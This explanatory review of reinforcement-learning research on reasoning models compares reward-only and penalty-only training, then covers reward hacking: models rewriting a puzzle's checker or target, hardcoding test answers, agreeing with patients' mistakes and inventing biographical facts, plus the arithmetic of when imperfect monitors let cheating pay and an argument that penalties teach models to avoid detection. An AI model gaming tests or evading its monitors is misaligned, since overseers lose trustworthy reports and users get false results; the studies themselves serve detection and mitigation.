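On MATH, penalties alone raised pass@1 by 12.5 points, to within a point of GRPO and PPO, and left pass@256 unchanged. Rewards alone raised pass@1 almost as much but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points, and the rewards-only model was already worse than the untrained one at four attempts. Results on the other two tests were similar, but those tests are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7 and 53.3 percent is two problems.

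The last row shows Weighted-REINFORCE, which Zhu and colleagues proposed as a compromise. It keeps the full penalty for wrong answers and multiplies the reward for right ones by 0.1.

Qwen3-4B can either answer directly or reason at length first. When it was trained with penalties alone to answer directly, its pass@1 on MATH reached 94.0 percent, compared with 94.5 percent for the same model when it reasons at length. GRPO did about as well. Training with rewards alone brought no improvement and lowered the scores on MATH and AMC23. The model evidently already had the ability, and suppressing its errors was enough to bring it out.

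### Why penalties kept more of the right answers

Zhu and colleagues start their explanation from the same formula as the squeezing effect, by which a penalty moves the model towards alternatives that were already plausible. If the model was trained on a lot of mathematics, many of those alternatives are right. The formula also limits the damage, because it hardly changes a token with a probability close to one, such as an ordinary piece of grammar in a wrong answer. Updates for a problem also stop once the model no longer makes mistakes on it.

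This can't be the whole explanation, because rewards alone and penalties alone have the same objective. Rewards alone maximize P, the probability of a right answer, which is equivalent to minimizing 1 − P, as penalties alone do. With freshly sampled answers, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update, so both methods would on average change the model in the same way. The gap in the scores must therefore come from the particular answers the model samples and from details such as reusing a batch for several updates.

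Sampling could matter on problems the model can already solve. Suppose the model splits its answers evenly between two correct methods. Under rewards alone, whichever method happens to be sampled more often is reinforced more, so it becomes more frequent and can eventually crowd out the other. Under penalties alone, the split stays the same because there are no wrong answers to penalize. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports this account, attributing the fall in pass@256 under standard training to continued updates on problems the model can already solve. Some previously unsolvable problems became solvable, but a larger number of solvable ones became unsolvable. Restricting the updates to the problems with the lowest success rate raised pass@256 above the untrained model's on difficult tests.

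Measurements of entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options, also suggest that rewards cause most of the narrowing. Entropy stayed close to the untrained model's under penalties alone but dropped quickly under rewards alone. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found the same in models trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, or only on tokens with advantages of zero or less. Training on advantages of zero or more reduced entropy more than any other method in the comparison.

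### Two papers that blame penalties too

Peng et al. and Wang et al. reach a less favorable conclusion from the same formula. They argue that penalties worsen the loss of diversity that rewards begin, because the most likely alternative gains the most probability.

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on six mathematics tests and on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@256 (pass@128 for the puzzles).

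| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 / 76.4 | 14.2 / 68.9 | 3.1 / 28.7 |
| GRPO | 41.7 / 76.1 | 23.3 / 69.5 | 34.0 / 48.6 |
| Rewards alone | 39.5 / 72.5 | 20.6 / 67.8 | 27.3 / 43.6 |
| Penalties alone | 39.5 / 80.3 | 22.5 / 69.7 | no result |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 41.5 / 80.2 | 22.4 / 68.1 | 0.8 / 3.9 |
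| Their own method | 43.4 / 80.5 | 24.0 / 70.8 | 34.6 / 55.1 |

On mathematics, these results mostly agree with the earlier ones. Penalties alone did better than GRPO at 256 attempts with both models, and clearly better with Qwen. On a single attempt, accuracy was lower than under GRPO, by 2.2 points for Qwen and 0.8 points for Llama. The same researchers had found that penalties alone only slow the shift of probability towards the top-ranked token, but the model evidently still found more solutions.

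The researchers' own method makes two small changes, spreading 1 percent of the reward over the three top-ranked tokens and strengthening the penalty on a top-ranked token by 10 percent. It does this only for the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy, where the model is choosing between real alternatives. When the researchers applied it to every token, pass@1 fell by 9.3 points. In separate tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the reward change raised pass@256 from 76.1 to 78.9 percent, and the penalty change raised it to 79.9 percent. So penalizing the right tokens can add diversity, even in a model that also receives rewards.

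Wang and colleagues tried telling the model what should increase. When an answer is wrong, their method pushes down each of its tokens and also raises the combined probability of the eight tokens that the original model ranked highest at that point, leaving out the penalized one. They call this set of tokens the anchor. The training objective for a wrong answer replaces the usual probability ratio with

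λ × π(wrong token) / π_old(wrong token) − β × π(anchor) / π_ref(anchor),

where π is the current model's probability, π_old its probability when it produced the answer, and π_ref the original model's. Training lowers this quantity. The researchers set λ to 1.05 and β to 0.1, so the pull towards the anchor is much weaker than the push.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method raised average pass@1 across five mathematics tests from 48.7 percent under GRPO to 50.7 percent. It raised the average score for many attempts (256 on three tests and 16 on the other two) from 76.6 to 78.1 percent. Without the anchor, the slightly stronger penalty scored 48.9 and 76.3 percent, about the same as GRPO, so the gain came from specifying where the probability should go. A more common safeguard, which penalizes any departure from the original model's probabilities, did worse than plain GRPO on both measures.

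The anchor worked less well on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. GRPO cut that model's score with many attempts from 55.1 to 43.8 percent, and anchoring raised it only to 47.1 percent, recovering less than a third of the loss. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of the approach that emphasizes wrong answers, but only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It scored 77.4 percent with many attempts, slightly better than GRPO, so emphasizing penalties did not reduce diversity in that test.

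### Which tokens the penalties fall on

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested the disputed step more directly in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Making the penalties in wrong answers five times stronger raised entropy when they applied this to the most probable fifth of tokens, and lowered it when they applied this to the least probable fifth. Both interpretations of the formula are therefore right, but for different tokens.

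A model samples its own answers during training, so most of the tokens in its wrong answers are ones it ranked highly. That is probably why penalties alone preserve diversity overall, even though some penalties reduce it.

A more concentrated model can be better or worse, depending on which answer is most likely. In the earlier example with three options, penalizing B raised the probability of A and lowered that of C. This improves pass@1 if A is right. If A is wrong, the model will produce it more often and training will then penalize it. The lasting loss occurs when A and C are both right, because training won't penalize A, so no later penalty will restore C.

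### Models and tasks on which penalties alone failed

Tang and colleagues also repeated the split training on three models. Penalties alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though less than standard training did, and pass@32 was comparable under the two methods. Penalties alone and rewards alone each damaged a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

Under penalties alone, the third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, had a score that went up and down without lasting progress, and it eventually produced garbled characters in place of wrong answers. The researchers attribute this to repeated penalties moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became common. Under rewards alone, the same model began guessing answers without working through the problem, and its score dropped sharply before recovering. The model imitating DeepSeek-R1 gave longer responses under penalties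 alone and shorter ones under rewards alone, although neither procedure scored length.

Garbled text can have high entropy, so preserving entropy is not enough to preserve ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* likewise describes falling entropy as a symptom of pass@k inversion rather than a sufficient explanation for it.

The logic puzzles were even harder for Weighted-REINFORCE, which relies mostly on penalties. It reduced pass@1 on SynLogic from 3.1 to 0.8 percent. It also hurt performance beyond the puzzles, lowering pass@1 on BBH, a separate set of reasoning tasks, from 42.4 to 15.4 percent. Peng and colleagues conclude that relying solely on negative samples is insufficient for hard tasks, but the method they tested here does give right answers a small reward. Their own method began with 50 steps of ordinary GRPO on these puzzles, which may have helped it get past the hardest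 stage.

The results for mathematics and the puzzles probably differed because the model had better alternatives to its wrong answers in mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve 96.9 percent of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so there was nearly always a right answer that could become more probable. Qwen2.5-7B could solve only 28.7 percent of the puzzles within 128 attempts, so for most puzzles, making one wrong answer less probable mainly made other wrong answers more probable.

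### Training time and a small reward for right answers

The length of training also matters. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably when they trained with penalties alone for hundreds of updates, so the protections in the formula don't last indefinitely. Weighted-REINFORCE did not show this decline. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps, each with several updates, which may partly explain their worse results.

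A small reward for right answers also seems to prevent the failures on other models. Tang and colleagues tested Weighted-REINFORCE on the two models that penalties alone had failed to improve. Averaged over five tests, it scored 45.3 percent on Qwen3-8B-Base and 60.9 percent on the model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that uses right and wrong answers equally, scored 44.1 and 60.1 percent. In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones worked best.

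The same small reward was not enough on SynLogic, probably because the penalties outweighed the rewards by roughly 300 to 1 at the start. The untrained model got 3.1 percent of answers right, and each right answer counted a tenth as much as a wrong one. On MATH, where the untrained model was right 63.2 percent of the time, the ratio was about 6 to 1.

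## Penalties for cheating on coding tests

In the mathematics experiments, a program checked each answer, so penalties fell only on actual errors. Cheating on a coding test is harder to penalize, because a solution that cheats passes the test and earns the full reward. The developer needs a separate detector for cheating, and what the model learns depends partly on the detector's mistakes. The easiest starting point is a task where the detector makes no mistakes.

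### A puzzle whose checker the model can edit

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task in which a model can easily cheat and researchers can measure the cheating exactly. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. One file contains the puzzle and another contains the program that checks the answer. The model returns edited versions of both, so it can either solve the puzzle or change the files so that a wrong answer passes. Training rewards whatever passes the returned checker. The researchers also test each expression against the original puzzle, and count it as cheating if it passes only the returned checker.

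They first trained eight models on the task with GRPO. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at solving the puzzles. The researchers then added a common preparatory step for those six, training them to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's model o4-mini. All of these solutions had passed the check, but about 1.2 percent were cheats, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer.

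After the imitation training, the models still almost never cheated, but some began cheating often within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent during training and over 96 percent in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent.

A larger share of cheating examples could overcome some of this resistance. The researchers used sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20 percent showed cheating. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80 percent of the time at all three shares, but it started sooner when the share was higher.

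Models with different training histories also cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had imitated o4-mini, nearly always replaced the checker with one that accepted any answer. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, left the checker intact and changed the puzzle. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it worked out that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 is 175 and changed the target to 175. The larger model probably learned its method from o4-mini, which had tampered with the checker too, but the two models also differ in size, so this comparison can't prove it. As with instinctive drift, the form of the unwanted behavior seems to have depended on the learner's existing tendencies.

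### Penalties that left cheating partly rewarded

Khalifa and colleagues then tried to suppress the cheating in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible model. An honest solution still earned 1 and a failure 0, but a cheat earned 1 − p, where the penalty p was 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Detection was exact because a model can cheat on this task only by changing something it should have left alone. Comparing the returned files with the originals reveals any such change.

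All three penalties brought cheating below 20 percent, and larger penalties worked better. Honest performance recovered and kept improving throughout training.

Warnings in the prompt not to tamper with the checker suppressed cheating even faster, but they reduced the share of puzzles the model really solved, which fell to zero under the stricter warning and settled near 40 percent under the milder one. A low cheating rate therefore doesn't mean that honest solutions have replaced the cheats. Removing the cheating examples before the imitation training worked best. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles.

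The penalties also reduced cheating on HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises on which the model had not been trained. The model usually cheated by writing the expected answers to the visible tests into its code. Comparing files would not reveal this, so the researchers used another language model as a judge. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, 38% were cheats after training without a penalty, and this share fell to 15% as the penalty increased. The original model's rate was 3%, so the penalty prevented about two thirds of the increase seen without it. These figures are approximate because the judge's labels agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human annotators.

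### When a penalized cheat still gains probability

Even with the largest penalty, a cheat earned a reward of 0.25, more than an honest failure. GRPO can still make such a cheat less likely if the group's average reward is above 0.25. The table shows the advantages, not divided by the standard deviation, for groups of eight answers, as in Countdown-Code.

| Group | Reward for a cheat | Average reward | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a cheat | Advantage of a failure |
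|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes, 4 cheats, 2 failures | 1 (no penalty) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 successes, 4 cheats, 2 failures | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| 6 cheats, 2 failures | 0.25 | 0.1875 | none in group | 0.0625 | −0.1875 |

When a group of attempts includes two honest solutions, the penalty makes cheating less probable and more than doubles the reinforcement of honest solutions. But cheats still score highest in a group that contains only cheats and failures, so training makes cheating more probable despite the penalty.

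There is a simple rule for which of these happens. Suppose a group has s successes, c cheats and f failures. Its average reward is [s + c(1 − p)] / (s + c + f), and a cheat earns less than this average exactly when

1 − p < s / (s + f).

The right-hand side is the model's success rate when it answers honestly, so a penalty of 0.25 suppresses cheating only on puzzles that the model solves in more than 75 percent of its honest attempts. Penalties of 0.50 and 0.75 lower that threshold to 50 and 25 percent. This fits the finding that larger penalties worked better. It may also explain why even the smallest penalty worked, since the model trained on clean examples could solve about 78 percent of the puzzles.

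Dividing by the standard deviation makes the problem worse when no answer is an honest success, because the size of the gap between the two remaining reward levels then no longer affects the advantages. In the group of six cheats and two failures, each cheat gets an advantage of 0.58 whether it earns the full point or only 0.25. This push toward cheating is stronger than the push against it in the group with two successes, where a cheat's advantage becomes −0.33. On a puzzle the model can't solve, any penalty smaller than the full reward thus has the same effect as no penalty. A penalty equal to the reward would give cheats the same score as failures, and only a larger one would give them a lower score.

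### Detectors that make mistakes

Most kinds of cheating leave less clear evidence than an edited file. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied what happens when the detector can make mistakes. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in three settings, each with a flawed reward.

| Setting | What the reward was meant to encourage | Unwanted behavior that also paid |
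|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Code that passes the tests | Replacing the function that runs the tests |
| Medical questions | Agreement with a physician's answer | Agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion, for half the reward |
| Short biographies | Detail, accuracy and good writing | Inventing facts, because detail counted double |

The researchers ran each version of the training ten times, with the data in a different order each time. They did not teach the model to cheat beforehand. *Steering RL Training* (2025), their earlier report on the programming setting, found that the untrained model cheated or tried to cheat in only 0.09 percent of its answers. Without a penalty, the model typically discovered the cheat after 80 to 100 training steps.

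Most of the comparisons come from the programming setting, where a correct solution earned 3 points and code that compiled earned another 0.5. A flagged answer normally lost 3 points. A run counted as a failure if cheats came to outnumber correct answers or the rate of correct answers fell below half its original level.

The researchers tested two realistic detectors. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was a judge, a larger language model that scored each answer. On sample answers collected beforehand, the probe was right 76 percent of the time and the judge 86 percent. Yet most runs with either detector ended in cheating. Final programming performance was slightly better than the untrained model's with the judge and slightly worse with the probe.

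The researchers compared the real detectors with artificial ones, which they made by taking the true labels and reversing some at random. Artificial detectors with 70 and 90 percent accuracy matched or beat real detectors that were at least as accurate, both at suppressing cheating and at preserving performance. Random errors therefore did less harm than systematic ones. Models can learn to escape a detector whose errors follow a pattern, but if the errors are random, every version of a cheat is equally likely to escape the penalty, so the model gains nothing by switching versions.

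For the same reason, a judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well its penalties will work. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were almost equally accurate as judges, at about 85 and 86 percent. But the model trained with GLM 5.1's penalties cheated less and solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for the model trained with Qwen3 235B's.

However, some detectors with systematic errors worked well. The probe that failed was trained on general examples of deception, while a probe trained on examples of this particular cheat suppressed it. Gathering those examples required three earlier runs in which the model was allowed to cheat. In the 2025 experiments, a probe trained this way prevented cheating in all three penalized runs, even though it was only about 80 percent accurate during training.

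### Whether cheating still pays on average

Wong and colleagues explain the results for the artificial detectors by comparing the average rewards for cheating and for trying to solve the problem. With a 90 percent accurate detector, nine cheats in ten lose their 3 points and keep only the 0.5 for code that compiles, while the tenth keeps all 3.5:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

When cheating began to spread, about 35 percent of honest attempts were succeeding, so an honest attempt earned an average reward of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 before penalties. The detector wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten, and the resulting penalties lower that average by 0.3, to about 1.25. At this detector accuracy, honest attempts earn more reward on average than cheating.

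The result reverses when the detector is 70 percent accurate. A cheat earns 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.40, while an honest attempt earns 1.55 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.65. The two are equal at 82.5 percent accuracy. At 50 percent, which is no better than chance, a cheat earns 2.00 and an honest attempt earns 0.05.

The runs followed this calculation only loosely. More accurate artificial detectors led to better performance after training, as the calculation implies. But the 70 percent detector did at least as well as the real ones, even though the calculation gives cheating more than twice the expected reward of honesty with that detector. The 2025 results fit even less well. Cheating rose above 20 percent in only one of the runs with penalties, which used the 90 percent detector, and in none of the three runs with the 70 percent detector.

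*Steering RL Training* explains the failure at 90 percent. The average for honest attempts includes problems the model can solve. On a problem it can't solve, an honest answer earns only 0.5 for compiling, or 0.2 after allowing for false alarms, while cheating earns 0.8. The model therefore has an incentive to cheat on its hardest problems even when honesty earns more overall, as in the group of six cheats and two failures.

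The success of the 70 percent detector is harder to explain. The calculation covers the reward for a cheat once the model produces it, but the model has to find the cheat by chance first, and it almost never cheated at the start. Frequent false alarms also make the rewards noisier, which could make any strategy, including cheating, slower to learn. The 2025 runs lasted 200 steps, half as long as the later ones, so cheating might have appeared with more training. Three runs are also too few to rule out luck.

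### The size of the penalty

The same comparison shows how large a penalty needs to be. Let R be the reward for passing the tests, P the penalty, a the detector's accuracy and q the success rate of honest attempts. A cheat earns R − aP on average, and an honest attempt earns qR − (1 − a)P. (Both also earn the points for compiling, which cancel.) Honesty pays better when

P > R(1 − q) / (2a − 1).

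With R = 3 and q = 0.35, the penalty has to exceed 1.95 points if the detector is perfect, 2.4 if it is 90 percent accurate and 4.9 if it is 70 percent accurate. At 50 percent no penalty is large enough, because the detector penalizes honest answers as often as cheats. With a perfect detector and a reward of 1, the formula becomes the rule for Countdown-Code. The formula applies only if the detector's errors are random and equally common for cheats and honest answers, so it is at best a rough guide for a real detector.

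*Steering RL Training* suggests raising the penalty from 3 to 4 points. With a 90 percent accurate detector, a cheat would then earn −0.10 on average, which is worse than an honest failure. The researchers warn that larger penalties also punish wrongly flagged answers more, which may harm programming performance.

Wong and colleagues tested this trade-off with penalties of half, one and two times the reward for a correct solution. The smallest penalty did not reduce cheating, and larger penalties suppressed it more. Lowering the detector's threshold also helped, so that it flagged more cheats but raised more false alarms.

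In runs where the largest penalty varied with the detector's score instead of being all or nothing, nearly every answer lost some points, and from the start the average loss was close to the reward for a correct solution. In 40 percent of these runs, the penalty suppressed cheating, but the model largely stopped giving correct answers and gave useless ones instead.

### Discarding flagged answers

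A developer can also discard the flagged answers so that they don't change the model's probabilities. This avoids making honest answers less likely when the detector flags them by mistake. In the 2025 experiments, discarding answers preserved programming performance slightly better than penalizing them, by 2.3 percentage points at equal accuracy. But across the same number of runs for each method, cheating rose above 20 percent in four runs with discarding and one with penalties.

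Discarding cheating attempts could fail even with a perfect detector. When Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every one, cheating still took over in four of ten runs.

The cause was the definition of cheating, which counted an answer as a cheat only if it successfully replaced the test function and did not solve the problem. Some answers replaced the function and also solved the problem, so they stayed in the training data and earned the full reward. Training therefore kept teaching the model to replace the function. The discarded cheats did not train the model against doing so, and it never learned to avoid cheating.

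Discarding a flagged answer does not push the model away from it, as a penalty would. This can be an advantage when the detector has exploitable errors, because the model gets less information about them. The researchers therefore recommend discarding answers flagged by a probe, with a threshold low enough to also remove many partial attempts to cheat. When a judge flagged the answers instead, discarding them worked no better than penalizing them.

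### Easier problems

The formula implies that honesty needs less protection when honest attempts succeed more often. Wong and colleagues tested this by varying the difficulty of the programming problems while keeping the number of problems and the final test the same. The untrained model solved about 20 percent of the hard set, 38 percent of the medium set and 49 percent of the easy set.

With no detector, every run on the hard set ended in cheating, but only 60 percent of those on the easy set did. On the easy set, cheating also started about 70 steps later on average, and the trained models scored about 4 points higher on the test. The researchers continued the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps to see whether cheating was only delayed, and the rates hardly changed.

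The group average explains this better than the average-reward calculation does. By average reward alone, an undetected cheat should eventually win however easy the problems are, because it always earns full marks. But if a model solves a problem in 20 percent of its attempts, the first cheat in a large group beats the group average by about 2.4 points. If it solves the problem in half its attempts, the cheat's lead is about 1.5 points, and the honest solutions in the group also gain probability. If it succeeds on every attempt, a cheat has no advantage. Easy problems therefore reinforce cheating less at first, and they reinforce honest solutions before the model discovers the cheat.

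### Medical answers and biographies

Wong and colleagues then combined these lessons in the other two settings. They lowered the detectors' thresholds, replaced some difficult prompts with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and discarded the answers that the probe flagged instead of penalizing them.

On medical questions, the original probe did not reduce agreement with patients' mistakes. The improved probe reduced it by 22.4 percentage points, and the improved judge by 23.2. Both brought agreement down to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward, with little or no loss in the quality of the medical answers.

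The biographies show more clearly what replaced the unwanted behavior, because the researchers scored detail and accuracy separately.

| Model | Detail score | Share of claims supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Trained with the flawed reward | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Flawed reward and original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Flawed reward and improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |
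| Trained with detail counted normally | 0.37 | 0.49 |

With the improved judge, the model's biographies became more accurate than before training, although not as accurate as when the researchers corrected the reward itself. The improved probe reduced the rate of invented biographies by only about 9 points, compared with 86 for the judge, and caught about 30 percent of the inventions that emerged during training.

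### Whether penalties teach models to avoid detection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that if rewards depend only on outward behavior, penalties for misbehavior will eventually teach a capable AI to avoid getting caught. Developers can penalize only the lies they detect, and no developer detects every lie. Because some undetected lies are rewarded, he expects training to settle on the rule "don't lie if you'll be caught," which the rewards consistently support, instead of "don't lie."

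One objection is that learners may favor the simpler rule. Byrnes replies that reinforcement learning already produces conditional rules when they earn more reward. For example, a program that plays Pac-Man can learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue. Another suggestion is to stage tempting opportunities to misbehave and penalize the AI for taking them. Byrnes compares the AI to a prisoner caught trying to escape, who learns which escapes fail but would still leave if the guards were gone.

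The experiments with real detectors support part of this argument. The penalties applied only to detected cheats, and most models went on cheating. But the artificial detectors also missed many cheats and still suppressed cheating as well as the real ones or better, which limits the argument. A detector may not have to be perfect if the model can't predict its errors. However, a real detector's errors are rarely that random, and a more capable model might find patterns in them that Qwen3-4B would miss.

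The HumanEval result seems to count against Byrnes, because penalties for editing files also reduced the writing of expected answers into code, a kind of cheating that comparing files could not detect. Learning only to avoid the detector would not explain that reduction. But the penalties also gave the model less practice at cheating successfully, and that alone could have kept the habit from spreading.

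None of these experiments tests Byrnes's main claim, which is about what a much more capable AI would do if it were confident that nobody would catch it. He accepts that developers can train away obvious misbehavior in current models. Replacing a test function is obvious to anyone who reads the code, so even suppressing it completely would not test his prediction about subtler behavior.

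## Penalties added one after another to a flawed reward model

The coding experiments each penalized a kind of cheating the researchers already knew about. A reward model can encourage many habits at once, and developers rarely know in advance which ones. Baldo and colleagues therefore built Dynalize, a method that looks for such habits during training and adds a penalty for each one it finds. Each penalty suppresses one habit, but the reward model still scores everything else as before, so substitute behaviors seem likely.

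### How Dynalize adds and removes penalties

The reward for a reply y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ Σⱼ hⱼ(x, y),

where r_RM is the reward model's score, and hⱼ is 1 if the reply shows penalized habit j and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set λ to 0.5, so a reply with three penalized habits loses 1.5 points.

Every five training steps in Dynalize, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 recent replies, labeled to show which scored above their group's average. It looks for a bad habit among the high-scoring replies and can add one penalty at a time. The habit has to appear in replies to at least two prompts, and another check rejects penalties that repeat an existing one. A smaller model, called the detector, checks every reply in training against the current list of penalties. Dynalize retires a penalty when no reply sampled at a training step triggers it.

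A penalized habit may be harmless in a single reply. Starting one reply with "Okay" is fine, for example, but a counselor who starts most replies that way sounds mechanical.

### Results in counseling and story writing

Baldo and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, it wrote the next reply in a counseling conversation, scored by a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. In the second, it wrote short stories, scored by a reward model trained on human preferences between stories. Each run lasted 200 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 prompts.

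The researchers measured quality separately from the reward with two benchmarks. MindEval rates simulated counseling sessions from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100.

| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counseling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
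| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Training without penalties led to reward hacking. The reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. With Dynalize, the benchmark score peaked higher and then fell much less.

In counseling, most of the benefit was in how natural the replies sounded. On the part of MindEval that marks down repeated phrases and formulaic structure, the model trained without penalties ended at 2.52 and the Dynalize model at 3.66. The gaps on the other four parts were between 0.19 and 0.35.

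GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, so it might have favored replies that avoided the faults it had listed. The researchers had two other models rate the same counseling sessions, and Dynalize's advantage was at least as large in both sets of ratings. They report no such check for the stories.

### Replies that opened with "Okay"

When the counseling model trained on the reward model alone, the share of its replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. Under Dynalize the share rose the same way at first, even though five other penalties were already active. It stopped rising only after step 47, when the proposer added a penalty for conversational filler and gave "Okay, so" as an example. The earlier penalties, for faults such as asking several questions at once, had not made the model avoid formulaic replies in general.

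By the end of training without penalties, the story model used the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. The reasoning it wrote before each story also became more repetitive, although the reward model never scored that reasoning. The share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, rose from 1 to 59 percent.

### The 20 counseling penalties

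Dynalize found 20 habits to penalize in counseling. The most common ones became much rarer but never disappeared. The model still sometimes told patients what they had supposedly realized, asked several questions at once or opened with filler, so those penalties stayed active to the end. Between steps 152 and 182, the proposer identified five rarer habits, including overusing dashes and assuring patients that an exercise would not be a burden. These habits vanished within a few steps, and Dynalize retired their penalties.

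Retiring a penalty doesn't guarantee that the habit is gone. In the story task, Dynalize added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and had to reintroduce it at step 45.

At the end of training, the researchers checked replies to new prompts for all 20 habits. The model trained without penalties showed more than four habits per reply on average, and the Dynalize model showed fewer than two. Without penalties, the average nearly tripled during training, so it must have started at around one and a half. The penalties therefore seem to have done more to keep the habits from spreading than to remove them.

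Some of the 20 penalties are very similar. Five of them, added between steps 25 and 177, concern explanations the patient did not ask for, such as how an exercise affects the nervous system. The model may have moved to kinds of explanation the existing penalties did not cover, much as Dunham's pigeons moved from the key to the wall beside it. Or the proposer may have described the same habit again, and the duplicate check missed it.

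One pair of sample replies hints at a similar shift. When a patient said that irritation "kinda took over", the model trained without penalties began its reply with "Okay", while the Dynalize model began with "Got it." But the paper doesn't report how often either model used "Got it", and one example could easily be chance.

### Retraining the reward model

Penalties leave the flaws in a reward model in place, so Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct them. They took replies that triggered no penalties and that the original reward model had scored in the top quarter. They paired each one with a reply that showed at least one penalized habit in response to the same prompt, and labeled the unpenalized reply as preferred. This produced about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 before training a new reward model.

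The new reward model predicted human preferences about as well as the old one (78.61 percent accuracy versus 78.48 percent). But when the researchers trained the counseling model on it alone, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising.

The researchers then ran Dynalize with the new reward model and found 15 habits. These overlap with the original 20 more than the researchers' description of them as mostly different suggests. Six closely match earlier habits: two involve asking several questions at once, two involve restating the patient's words, one involves offering multiple-choice answers and one involves explaining the clinical rationale. Four more are loosely similar to earlier ones. Only about five are clearly new, such as asking how an exercise felt before the patient has tried it.

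One of the new habits in the second run was writing replies that were far too short, such as "Night." as the whole of a goodbye. This is nearly the opposite of the old habits, since most of the original penalties were for padding. The new training pairs could explain the short replies, because a one-word reply contains no padding.

The researchers also tried training on longer exchanges, in which the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model's input now included the earlier replies, so it might have scored repetition lower. Reward hacking still occurred, and Dynalize found some of the same habits as before.

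Other attempts to repair a reward model have worked better. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to find responses that the target reward model scored highly and another reward model scored poorly. Some had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. The researchers added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and a language model could train on the repaired reward model for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

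The two results are compatible because Baldo and colleagues retrained once, on habits from a single run, while Bukharin and colleagues searched for new weaknesses after each repair. However, the second result shows only that one method of attack stopped finding exploits, and others may remain.

It is often worth searching for exploits again after a repair. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) tested repairs to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring answers. An adversary model looked for bad answers that outscored honest ones, and the system added criteria to close each loophole. When the adversary attacked the repaired rubrics, it found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. After two rounds of repair, the honest answer scored highest on 33 percent of the tasks, up from 0.1 percent.

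### Whether the new habits were substitutes

A reward model can make many habits more common without anyone penalizing the others, so a newly discovered habit may not be a substitute for the ones already penalized. Dunham could compare each gerbil with its own steady baseline, but a model in training has none, so it should be compared with the same point in a run without penalties. A new habit counts as a substitute only if it is more common in the penalized run.

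Calculating advantages from a group average gives some reason to expect substitution. In this invented example, a reward model gives 0.4 points to replies with either of two bad habits and 0 to replies with neither. The table shows the advantages in a group of 16 replies, not divided by the standard deviation.

| Reply | Number in group | Advantage with no penalty | Advantage with a 0.5-point penalty on habit A |
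|---|---|---|---|
| Shows habit A | 8 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Shows habit B | 4 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Shows neither | 4 | −0.30 | −0.05 |

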